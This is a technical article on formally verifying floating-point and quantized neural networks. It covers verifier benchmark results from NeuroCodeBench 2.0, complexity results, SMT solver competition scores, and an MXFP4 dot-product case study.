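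Whole networks need other methods. Some of them encode logical formulas, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The network computes "a or b" as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). To rule out values between 0 and 1, the property requires

x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0.

The left side equals x below 0.5 and 1 − x from 0.5 upwards, so the equation holds only at 0 and 1. The verifier finds a counterexample exactly when the logical formula is satisfiable. Manino and colleagues generated formulas whose satisfiability they knew.

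Another group of networks learned to approximate a polynomial of one variable. It was again possible to try every float32 input in the training interval, find the largest error, and write properties with limits just above and just below it. The networks in a third group are built so that their output cannot change by more than their input does. The last group of artificial examples consists of Hopfield networks, which restore a list of signs after some have flipped.

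The remaining 331 programs come from VNN-COMP, the competition for network verifiers. Manino and colleagues converted the ONNX files to C and ran the known counterexamples on the C code. They removed two of the 208 false properties because no known counterexample still worked. For the 125 properties that are supposed to be true, they had to trust verifiers that reason over the real numbers.

Some other answers also depend on arguments about real numbers. For instance, the expected outputs of the Hopfield networks rest on the assumption that the activation function never decreases, but SoftSign sometimes does in float32. So a limit set exactly at the expected output could fail by a rounding error. These uncertainties are small compared with the differences between the verifiers.

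### What eight verifiers could decide

Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers with the settings their developers chose for the 2024 software verification competition. Each program had a limit of 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory. They do not name the SMT solvers the verifiers called, so the results compare complete tools rather than solvers.

| Verifier | True properties proved, of 450 | False properties refuted, of 462 | Wrong verdicts | No verdict |
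|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a verifier was right about 11% of the programs and wrong about 3%. CBMC gave by far the most correct verdicts, 371, but mainly because it found counterexamples. ESBMC proved the most true properties, and even it managed only 17% of them. (All of the study's authors have worked on ESBMC, but they ran the published version unchanged.)

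CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer reported counterexamples that don't exist. A user can expose these errors by running the program on the counterexample's inputs if the verifier supplies them, as CBMC does but Pinaka does not. PeSCo's wrong verdicts are more dangerous, because it declared ten false properties true.

The results by category show how quickly the verifiers reach their limits. "Average solved" is the share of programs that the average verifier decided correctly, and wrong verdicts are in brackets:

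| Category | Programs | Average solved | CBMC | ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 69 (7) | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 23 (33) | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 22 (33) | 25 |
| Networks with limited slope | 108 | 9.8% | 55 | 16 |
| Networks for logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 41 (24) | 16 |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6.6% | 45 | 6 |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 5.9% | 36 (24) | 0 |
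| VNN-COMP, reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 80 | 0 |
| VNN-COMP, probability density | 35 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The 3% for the reinforcement-learning networks comes entirely from CBMC, which solved 80 of the 296 problems, while the other seven verifiers solved none. These networks have two hidden layers with 64 to 256 neurons each, which is small for verifiers that use real arithmetic.

Ten of the 16 problems that ESBMC solved for the networks with limited slope involve the smallest networks, whose layers have four neurons. These networks have 69 to 77 parameters each, by Manino and colleagues' formula. On the larger ones, which have at least 233 parameters, ESBMC found a few counterexamples but proved none of the true properties. It did slightly better on the networks for logical formulas, where it solved every problem with five logical variables. Those networks have 122 to 322 parameters,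 but many of their weights are 0, 1 or −1, so multiplying by them is trivial.

### Missing functions, rejected programs and slow solving

Not every failure in these tests means that floating-point solving is too slow, because some verifiers rejected programs before a solver could affect the result. 2LS answered "unknown" for 894 of the 912 programs. Its log shows that it refuses programs with certain mathematical functions, although only 180 of the programs call such functions.

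CPAchecker stopped with an error on 318 programs. One cause was `memset`, a standard C function that fills a block of memory. CPAchecker has a setting to support this function, but the competition configuration disabled it. UAutomizer's first stage could not handle basic operations such as absolute value and maximum, so it had to restart in a slower mode.

Mathematical functions such as exp and tanh cause a different problem because C programs call them from a library, and the verifier doesn't have the library's code. CBMC allows such a function to return almost any number, sometimes within a sensible range such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. A counterexample can therefore include a value of exp or tanh that no real library would return.

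The authors of the first NeuroCodeBench had planned to supply the missing functions. For version 2.0, Manino and colleagues tried two sets of definitions. One comes from MUSL, a C library that aims for small errors. The other comes from CORE-MATH, whose functions return the exact result rounded once. These are the totals for all 912 programs, again with wrong verdicts in brackets:

| Verifier | Without definitions | With MUSL | With CORE-MATH |
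|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 (121) | 354 (25) | 375 (69) |
| ESBMC | 162 (0) | 147 (3) | 131 (0) |
| Pinaka | 115 (82) | 123 (5) | 112 (24) |
| PeSCo | 49 (10) | 46 (45) | 48 (10) |
| CPAchecker | 37 (0) | 46 (17) | 39 (0) |
| UAutomizer | 36 (12) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The definitions corrected most of the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka but hardly increased the number of correct ones, probably because the definitions also make the formulas larger. Manino and colleagues think that MUSL often does better than CORE-MATH because CORE-MATH calculates in float64 and then rounds the result to lower precision. The definitions did not help ESBMC, which already uses some of MUSL's definitions internally. With the definitions added, UAutomizer could no longer analyse any program, even those whose only activation function is ReLU.

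The missing functions explain only part of CBMC's errors. CBMC also gave 24 wrong verdicts on the networks for logical formulas, which contain none of these functions. Manino and colleagues ran the programs on the reported inputs and confirmed that the property held there. They did not find the cause, which may be a bug in CBMC's floating-point handling or in another part of the tool.

ESBMC is the best case for judging how far exact analysis can go, because all 750 of its failures were due to resource limits. It ran out of time on 539 programs and out of memory on 211. The solver may not have caused every timeout, since ESBMC must first execute the program symbolically to build the formula. On the networks for logical formulas, its memory use rises with the size of the network, then drops sharply above about 6,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues suggest that the runs above that size reached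 the time limit during symbolic execution, which needs less memory than SMT solving. If so, a faster floating-point solver would not have helped with the largest networks.

The evidence that the solver limits verification is stronger for the small networks, which ESBMC can turn into formulas quickly. For these networks, false properties were generally easier to check than true ones, as one would expect if the search for a proof takes most of the time.

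### ESBMC from 2018 to 2026

Manino and colleagues also ran the competition versions of ESBMC from nine years on the 912 programs. This selection shows the main changes:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 | 719 |
| 2021 | 211 | 115 | 586 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 | 176 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 | 181 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 671 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 798 |

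The jump in 2022 came from a bug in k-induction, an algorithm for proving properties of loops. The faulty version reported hundreds of properties as true without a valid proof. Many of these verdicts happened to be correct because about half of the properties are true, so a rise in correct verdicts doesn't necessarily mean that a verifier has improved.

The bug was not discovered until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2024 software verification competition included the collection, and developers could test their tools on it beforehand. Several told Manino and colleagues that they had fixed many errors in response. The 2026 competition included version 2.0, which had a smaller effect.

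Manino and colleagues' summary of the history as "non-monotonic but constant improvements" is generous. ESBMC solved half as many problems in 2026 as in 2025, and only four more than in 2018. The clear improvement is in its reliability, because the 2018 version gave 83 wrong verdicts and the 2026 version gave none. Manino and colleagues do not explain the latest drop, but all 798 failures in 2026 were timeouts, so a change in how ESBMC divides its time between its methods could be the reason.

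### Quantized networks

Solvers have had more success with networks whose values are short integers or fixed-point numbers. Binarized networks are the extreme case. Each weight and intermediate value has only two states, so the network can be written directly as a Boolean formula and checked with a SAT solver.

For networks with several bits per number, Giacobbe and colleagues translated the arithmetic into bit-vector formulas for an SMT solver. They found that a network that is robust with one number of bits can be vulnerable with more or fewer.

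Sena and colleagues observed the same effect on their two classifiers, which they tested with up to 32 bits. Each property in this table requires the classification to stay the same throughout a region around one input:

| Region | Property holds with | Property fails with |
|---|---|---|
| Iris versicolor, 40% of the input range | 6, 8 and 12–32 bits | 7 and 9–11 bits |
| Iris setosa, 50% of the input range | 6, 7 and 32 bits | 8–31 bits |
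| Letter U, 20 shades of grey | 7, 8, 10 and 12–32 bits | 9 and 11 bits |
| Letter A, 20 shades of grey | 7–13 bits | 14–32 bits (no verdict for 17 and 20) |

All of the iris properties hold with 6 bits because the format is so coarse, not because the network is especially safe. The sign and the whole-number part take up every bit, so an input between 0 and 1 can only be 0 or 1, and small changes barely affect the network's output. The other reversals happen with regions close to the largest the network can tolerate, where a slight change in a weight can change the result.

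Using fewer bits does not always make a query easier. Giacobbe and colleagues found that the median solving time increased with the number of bits. Sena and colleagues found that it increased only up to about 15 bits and then hardly changed, while solving times for individual queries differed by up to a factor of a million. They suspect that the size of the input region and the number of active neurons matter more than the number of bits.

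Verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, so some cases are probably much harder than any SAT problem of similar size. In 2021, however, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić made some queries up to a thousand times faster than with earlier methods by simplifying the bit-vector formula before the solver starts. For instance, their heuristics use bounds on a neuron's values to discard unnecessary cases and bits.

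A year later, Yedi Zhang and colleagues avoided bit vectors altogether with their verifier QVIP. It translates a quantized network into linear inequalities over integers and passes them to an integer-programming solver. This works because fixed-point rounding is easy to describe with integers. If a weighted sum v has to be divided by 64 and rounded down to q, the inequalities

64q ≤ v ≤ 64q + 63

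allow exactly one integer q, which is the correct result. Limiting a value to the largest number in the format is a choice between linear cases, like ReLU. The translation is exact, although the integer-programming solver may make rounding errors of its own.

Given the same queries and the same amount of time, QVIP solved more than the bit-vector methods and was up to a hundred times faster. The bit-vector solvers were at a disadvantage because they had to process adders and multipliers bit by bit. This translation is harder to apply to floating-point networks. The 64 in the inequalities is a constant, but in float32 it would vary with the exponent of the result, so each rounded operation would need a choice among as many as 254 exponents for normal numbers alone.

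## Why floating-point solvers are slower than real-arithmetic solvers

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) calls verification methods for IEEE floating-point arithmetic "extremely inefficient" and gives this as the reason researchers have concentrated on real-valued networks. It does not explain the inefficiency. There are several plausible explanations: rounding invalidates the algebra that makes real arithmetic easy, rounding breaks up the set of solutions, the circuits are too large, ranges are too imprecise, the problem is inherently harder, and too few people have worked on it. Each is partly right, but some account for much less of the slowdown than they seem to.

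### Adding up inequalities

Over the reals, the proof that y is at most x for the neuron y = ReLU((x + 4) − 4) is a Farkas certificate. In the active case, the solver adds four inequalities and gets the contradiction 0 < 0. With rounding, one of the four needs a correction. In the 6-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 5 are 1 apart, so rounding to nearest can change x + 4 by up to 0.5:

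| Over the reals | In the 6-bit format |
|---|---|
| s − x ≤ 4 | s − x ≤ 4.5 |
| t − s ≤ −4 | t − s ≤ −4 |
| y − t ≤ 0 | y − t ≤ 0 |
| x − y < 0 | x − y < 0 |
| Sum: 0 < 0 | Sum: 0 < 0.5 |

The line for t stays the same because s − 4 is exact here. The sum on the right is true, so the solver has no contradiction. (It could not have one, since the property is false in this format.)

Adding inequalities is still valid because the values in them are ordinary numbers, but the solver can no longer use the equation s = x + 4. If the query is instead whether y can exceed x by more than 0.5, the last line becomes x − y < −0.5, the sum is again 0 < 0, and the certificate is a correct proof about the 6-bit neuron. In float32 the correction is only 2^−22, so the same four lines prove that y never exceeds x by more than 2^−22.

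This repair doesn't work if the property is an exact equality. One such equality arises in compilers that handle MXFP4, a format that stores 4-bit numbers in blocks of 32. All the numbers in a block are multiplied by one shared scale, a power of two. To calculate the dot product of two blocks, software can scale every number first, or add up the unscaled products and scale the total. The two results are equal over the reals by the distributive law.

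*Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* gives an input for which scaling the products before adding them and scaling their total afterwards produce different float32 results. The unscaled products are 36 (29 times), −36, −4 and 0, and the two scales multiply to 2^118. Scaling the total gives the correct result, 1004 × 2^118, which is just below the largest float32 number. Scaling first and adding from left to right makes the running sum reach 1044 × 2^118 and overflow to infinity before the negative products are added. Scaling first and adding as a balanced tree, which sums each half of the block separately, gives the correct result. A solver for real arithmetic can prove the two forms equal by expanding the brackets, while a floating-point solver has to compare them operation by operation, and separately for each order of addition.

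The failure of algebraic laws such as associativity can't be the whole explanation, however. In a quantized network with fixed-point numbers, the order of additions doesn't affect a sum unless it overflows, and each neuron rounds only once, after adding up its products. Even so, Henzinger and colleagues judged that the bit-vector tools for such networks could not match the real-arithmetic verifiers Reluplex and Neurify in speed or in the size of network they could handle.

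### Solutions with gaps between them

Linear programming relies on the solutions of a list of linear inequalities forming a convex set, in which any point between two solutions is also a solution. Rounding breaks this property. If the input of the 6-bit neuron may go up to 2 instead of 1, y exceeds x at 0.625, 0.75, 0.875, 1.5 and 1.75, but not at 1 or 1.25, which lie between 0.875 and 1.5. In float32, the neuron with the constant 2^23 has a separate run of counterexamples below every whole number, so the input range from 0 to 100 contains 100 runs. To describe them exactly with linear inequalities, a solver needs either a case for each run or an integer variable.

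Henzinger and colleagues make a similar point about activation functions. Over the reals, ReLU has two straight pieces. In a quantized network it is a step function, and the number of steps doubles with each output bit, so a 6-bit output has 64 possible values. They argue that this makes methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient. But the verifier QVIP later outperformed the bit-vector methods by describing each rounding with an integer variable. So a large number of steps is not an obstacle by itself if a solver can describe them together.

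A verifier can replace the staircase of rounded values with a band wide enough to contain it, using the standard bound on rounding errors. The band is convex, so linear programming works again. In float32 the band is usually so narrow that Murray's certifier kept nearly all of its MNIST certificates. On converted linear problems, Ishii and colleagues' band method outperformed the floating-point solvers.

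So the gaps between solutions do little to explain the slowness when a property has a wide margin. They matter when the margin is smaller than the band, as it is for "y is at most x", and in float16, where the band is so wide that Murray's certifier proved nothing. A bit-blasting solver can't directly exploit a wide margin in either format, because it encodes every step, including those the property doesn't depend on.

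### Large circuits and clauses about bits

A real-arithmetic solver can treat a weighted sum as one equation, while bit-blasting the floating-point version produces thousands of gates per weight. Henzinger and colleagues report that in earlier experiments by Giacobbe and colleagues, leaving out the last bit of every variable halved the solving time on average. Solving time probably does not keep doubling with each added bit, because Sena and colleagues found that it stopped rising at about 15 bits.

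Henzinger and colleagues also tested ways to shrink the formula. Their network for MNIST had 52,650 parameters and 6-bit numbers, and the queries asked whether small changes to an image could change its classification. They added three simplifications to an existing bit-vector encoding:

- **Narrower sums.** A sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers may need 23 bits. The encoding first calculates a range for each sum and then uses only as many bits as that range requires.
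- **Shared multiplications.** If the formula already contains 3x, it can produce 6x by shifting 3x one place to the left, without another multiplier.
- **Simpler activation functions.** If the range shows that a neuron's input is never positive, the output is always 0, and the formula doesn't need the other cases.

They then switched off one simplification at a time:

| Simplification switched off | Queries solved, of 391 | Total time for the solved queries |
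|---|---|---|
| None | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| Narrower sums | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| Shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| Simpler activation functions | 88 | 83.2 hours |

The two simplifications that shrink the arithmetic circuits made almost no difference, while the one that removes ReLU cases more than tripled the number of solved queries. This suggests that the number of unresolved ReLU cases mattered much more than the number of gates, as it does in real arithmetic.

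The result may understate the effect of circuit size. Boolector, the SMT solver in these tests, runs a quick local search before it bit-blasts the formula. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the smaller circuits create more dependencies between variables, which makes this search less effective. Circuit size could also matter more for float32, because a multiplier for two float32 significands has 16 times as many partial-product bits as one for two 6-bit numbers.

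Another problem is that bit-blasting solvers learn clauses about bits instead of inequalities between numbers. The version of MathSAT that learns bounds on ranges solved about a third more unsatisfiable problems in the Griggio suite than the bit-blasting version. However, Bitwuzla also learns clauses about bits and later did well on the same kind of problem, which weakens this explanation.

### Lost links between neurons

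Solvers that narrow ranges avoid the circuits, but they treat two uses of the same value, as in x − x, as if they were independent. Fully connected layers make this problem unavoidable, because all neurons in a layer depend on the same inputs. Splitting the ranges gradually reduces the resulting error. This is feasible for a single input, but splitting the range of each of 784 pixels once produces 2^784 parts.

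Range-based solving works well on other formulas. In the QF_FP results of SMT-COMP (2025), the range-based solver Colibri solved 220 of 275 problems within 24 seconds each, while Bitwuzla solved 197. With the full 20 minutes, Bitwuzla solved 255 and Colibri solved 232.

Plain ranges have the same weakness over the reals, so floating-point arithmetic isn't the cause. Real-arithmetic verifiers avoid it by using bounds that are linear functions of the inputs. These bounds remain valid for a floating-point network if the verifier widens them to allow for rounding. Henzinger and colleagues chose ranges for their quantized networks because the activation functions have an upper limit as well as a lower one. The upper limit adds a bend that makes linear bounds less precise, but it also stops the ranges from growing. This argument for ranges doesn't apply to an ordinary float32 ReLU, which has no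 upper limit.

Bit-blasting keeps every link between uses of x, because they all connect to the same variables, but it is also slow on networks. Lost links therefore explain why range-based solvers are a poor substitute for bit-blasting on networks, but not why both are slow.

### Complexity classes

Another possible explanation, from complexity theory, is that exact machine arithmetic makes the problem harder for every algorithm. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and SAT is one of them.

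Katz and colleagues showed that verifying a ReLU network over the reals is NP-complete if the property consists of linear inequalities. Quantifier-free floating-point formulas are also NP-complete if the formats are fixed in advance. They are in NP because a solution is a list of short bit strings (32 bits per variable in float32) that a computer can check by evaluating the formula. They are as hard as SAT because 0 and 1 can represent "false" and "true", as they do in the NeuroCodeBench networks for logical formulas. The complexity class is therefore no reason to expect solvers to be slower for float32 than for the reals.

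The two problems do differ once the solver has chosen a case for every ReLU. Over the reals, only a list of linear inequalities remains, and linear programming can decide it in polynomial time. The corresponding float32 list is still NP-complete. To see why, take the condition

(x + 2^23) − 2^23 = x, with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

Over the reals, every x in the range satisfies the constraint, but in float32 the left side is always 0 or 1, so only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy it. With this constraint on every variable, linear inequalities can express any SAT problem. For example, "a or b or not c" becomes a + b + (1 − c) ≥ 1. Rounding alone can therefore create the same difficulty as the ReLUs.

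This shows that no floating-point method can be as dependably fast as linear programming unless P = NP. But the result concerns the worst case, and the construction needs an enormous constant in a specific place. Nothing in training favors such constants, so ordinary networks may be much easier to verify.

Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger result for quantized networks. Verification is PSPACE-hard if the output condition is a formula in QF_BV2bw, a logic with equality and bitwise "and", "or" and "not" on bit vectors. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most researchers believe that its hardest problems lie outside NP. Henzinger and colleagues conclude that quantized networks are slow to verify partly because the problem is harder, not only because the tools are inefficient.

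The theorem depends on how number widths are written. The 2 in QF_BV2bw means that they are written in binary, so a width of one billion bits takes only 30 digits. The proof uses such large widths. It starts from a logical formula containing "for all" and "there exists", such as "for every a there is a b that differs from a". If the formula has k "for all" variables, each neuron in the network is 2^k bits wide, with one bit for each combination of those variables' values.

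In the example, k is 1, so each neuron has two bits. The network always outputs 01 for a, which lists both values a can have, and its input determines the output for b. The two outputs must differ in both positions, so b must be 10, meaning that b is 1 when a is 0, and 0 when a is 1. A formula with 30 "for all" variables would need neurons more than a billion bits wide.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to float32, where every value has 32 bits and the problem is in NP. For the same reason, it can't explain the slow solving times for the 6-bit network in Henzinger and colleagues' experiments. They also acknowledge that their output conditions are more expressive than the linear inequalities users normally need.

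In a later paper, *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025), Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard consider networks whose input is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. According to *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025), verifying these networks is PSPACE-complete even if the width is written in unary, where a width of 32 takes 32 symbols, so the result doesn't rely on huge numbers. The difficulty probably arises because the verifier has to search for an entire graph instead of a fixed list of numbers.

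Rounding doesn't seem to be responsible, since comparable problems without quantization are at least as hard. The lecture notes list these results for finding a graph that gives a wanted output:

| Activation function, without quantization | Directed graphs | Undirected graphs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an upper limit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Ordinary ReLU | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

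NEXPTIME contains all of PSPACE, and a problem is "undecidable" if no algorithm always answers it correctly. Sälzer and colleagues show that the quantized problem is in PSPACE for any reasonable activation function. Fixed-width numbers therefore appear to make the worst case easier for graph networks with ordinary ReLUs.

### Specialised methods and engineering

Real-arithmetic verifiers owe much of their speed to methods designed for networks, and general solvers for real arithmetic also fail on all but very small ones. Floating-point solvers have had far less of this kind of work. In 2021, Henzinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied advanced techniques for speeding up the verification of quantized networks. Their own first attempt brought large gains on the MNIST network. The table shows how many queries each version solved, depending on how much every pixel could change.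 Lingeling and CaDiCaL are the SAT solvers that Boolector used:

| Largest change | Earlier encoding, Lingeling | Earlier encoding, CaDiCaL | New encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 92 | 99 of 99 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 94 of 99 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 71 of 96 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 54 of 97 |

Replacing the SAT solver with CaDiCaL led to 52 more solved queries and cut the median time for a solved query from 8,803 seconds to 2,798. The new encoding led to another 203 solved queries and cut the median to 5 seconds. Both changes kept the arithmetic exact, so most of the original slowness was avoidable.

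Float32 may not offer the same opportunities. Sharing multiplications requires weights that are equal or closely related. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that two random 8-bit weights are equal with probability 0.4%, but two floating-point weights are almost never equal. However, sharing multiplications contributed little. Simplifying activation functions contributed most, and it works just as well in float32 if the verifier rounds its bounds safely.

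General floating-point solvers are no longer improving quickly. Bitwuzla solved 252 of 275 problems in SMT-COMP's *QF_FP (Single Query Track)* (2024) and 255 in the 2025 competition, while Colibri went from 229 to 232 and cvc5 from 232 to 230. But individual solvers can still improve a lot. Z3-Owl, a modified version of Z3, solved 173 problems in 2025, while the version of Z3 it is based on solved 139. These results are weak evidence of what a solver designed for floating-point networks could achieve, because they cover only one year and the competing solvers have to handle formulas of every kind.

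### Competition scores

The SMT competition has categories for both kinds of arithmetic, so it might seem to offer a simple way to measure the gap. QF_LRA is the logic of quantifier-free linear real arithmetic, and QF_UFLRA adds functions without a fixed meaning. These results come from the SMT-COMP tables for QF_FP, SMT-COMP's for QF_BVFP, SMT-COMP's *QF_LRA (Model Validation Track)* (2025), the parallel track of SMT-COMP (2025), and SMT-COMP's *QF_UFLRA (Single Query Track)* (2025):

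| Logic | Kind of test | Problems | Solved by the best solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| QF_FP | one problem at a time | 275 | 255 (93%) |
| QF_BVFP | one problem at a time | 527 | 527 (100%) |
| QF_LRA | satisfiable problems only | 497 | 483 (97%) |
| QF_LRA | many processor cores per problem | 38 | 21 (55%) |
| QF_UFLRA | one problem at a time | 541 | 539 (99.6%) |

All five tests had a limit of 20 minutes per problem. The choice of problems evidently affects the score more than the arithmetic does. Floating-point arithmetic looks somewhat harder when QF_FP is compared with QF_UFLRA, but much easier when QF_BVFP is compared with the 38 parallel problems. The two QF_LRA scores differ by 42 percentage points, and the lower score comes from the test with more computing power.

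The share of problems solved measures how hard a collection is for current solvers, and the collections for different logics come from different applications. A QF_FP problem may describe a few lines of a program, while a QF_LRA problem may describe a large scheduling task. This difference remains even when the same solver runs on both collections. In 2025, cvc5 solved 538 of the 541 QF_UFLRA problems and 230 of the 275 QF_FP problems, but the two sets had no problems in common.

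Comparisons between years will also become harder, because the organisers of SMT-COMP reduced the number of problems for 2026. They did so because the 2025 competition took almost ten years of processor time.

### The same query in two logics

A fair test would give one solver the same problem in both floating-point and real arithmetic. The MXFP4 study comes closest, although its second version uses integers instead of real numbers. The solver must determine whether scaling before the addition can give a different float32 result from scaling after it, when the numbers in the two blocks are arbitrary and the scales stay within certain limits. For the limits used here, the correct answer is UNSAT.

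The floating-point version writes out every multiplication and addition in float32. The integer version relies on the small set of values that a 4-bit element can have: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Every element is a multiple of 0.5, so the product of two elements is n/4 for some whole number n between −144 and 144. If the two scales multiply to 2^t, each scaled product is

n × 2^(t − 2).

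All the products in the sum are therefore whole multiples of the same power of two, so they can be added by adding the whole numbers. For example, the blocks (6, −2) and (1.5, 3) give the products 9 and −6, so n is 36 and −24. These values of n add up to 12, which represents 12/4 = 3 before scaling and 3,072 after scaling if t is 10.

Float32 can store the product of any whole number up to 2^24 and a power of two, unless the product is too large or too small for the format. The additions are therefore exact for up to 116,508 terms. Only overflow and the rounding of extremely small results can make the two forms differ. The integer formula gives each intermediate sum a whole number and a label: finite, +∞, −∞ or NaN. After each addition, it checks whether the result overflowed. The overflow threshold depends on the unknown t, and multiplying a variable by 2^t isn't linear, so the formula contains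 a separate comparison for every t at which overflow is possible. The study proves that the formula matches float32 in every case, apart from the sign of zero.

These are the times in seconds when the additions run from left to right:

| Terms | cvc5, integers | cvc5, floating point | Bitwuzla, floating point | Z3, floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | over 3,600 | 14 | 1,251 |
| 4 | 0.89 | over 3,600 | 499 | not run |
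| 8 | 4.78 | not run | at least 69,238 | not run |

(The integer times are averages of elapsed time over three runs, and the others are processor times from single runs. The differences are far too large for this to matter.)

For cvc5, the integer version was at least 7,800 times faster with two terms and 4,000 times faster with four. Part of this gap is specific to cvc5, because Bitwuzla solved the two-term floating-point query more than 250 times faster than cvc5 did. Both solvers take their circuits from the same library, SymFPU. But going from two terms to eight increased Bitwuzla's time on the floating-point version almost 5,000-fold or more, compared with tenfold for the integer version.

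The two versions differ in more than their arithmetic. A person had already proved that the additions don't round and built this fact into the integer formula, while the floating-point solvers had to derive it one circuit at a time. The integer formula also has fewer possibilities to search, because two 4-bit elements have 256 combinations of codes but only 37 possible products, and a single variable for t replaces the two scales. The large speedup therefore shows how much a solver can gain when the formula encodes where rounding can't occur, rather than how much a change in arithmetic alone would slow it down.

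The study also provides evidence against worst-case complexity as an explanation. The whole numbers involved are small, so an algorithm could decide these queries in polynomial time by listing all the sums that can occur. The floating-point solvers were therefore slow on a family of problems that is easy in theory.

The times also do not measure the speed gap between floating-point and real-arithmetic solvers. Over the reals, the distributive law makes the two forms equal for all scales, so a real-arithmetic solver would answer UNSAT even outside the limits, where float32 results can differ. The integer version solves a harder problem, determining exactly where overflow matters, yet takes only seconds.

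Most networks can't use this shortcut. It works only when the products are small multiples of a common power of two, which is also true in the related formats MXFP6 and MXINT8. It fails for MXFP8 with E4M3 elements, because two products in the same block can differ by a factor of more than 2^35, so their sum may not fit into 24 bits. In an ordinary float32 network, even a single product can require 48 bits, so rounding is normal. The queries also differ from those about a trained network, in which the weights are constants and only the inputs vary.
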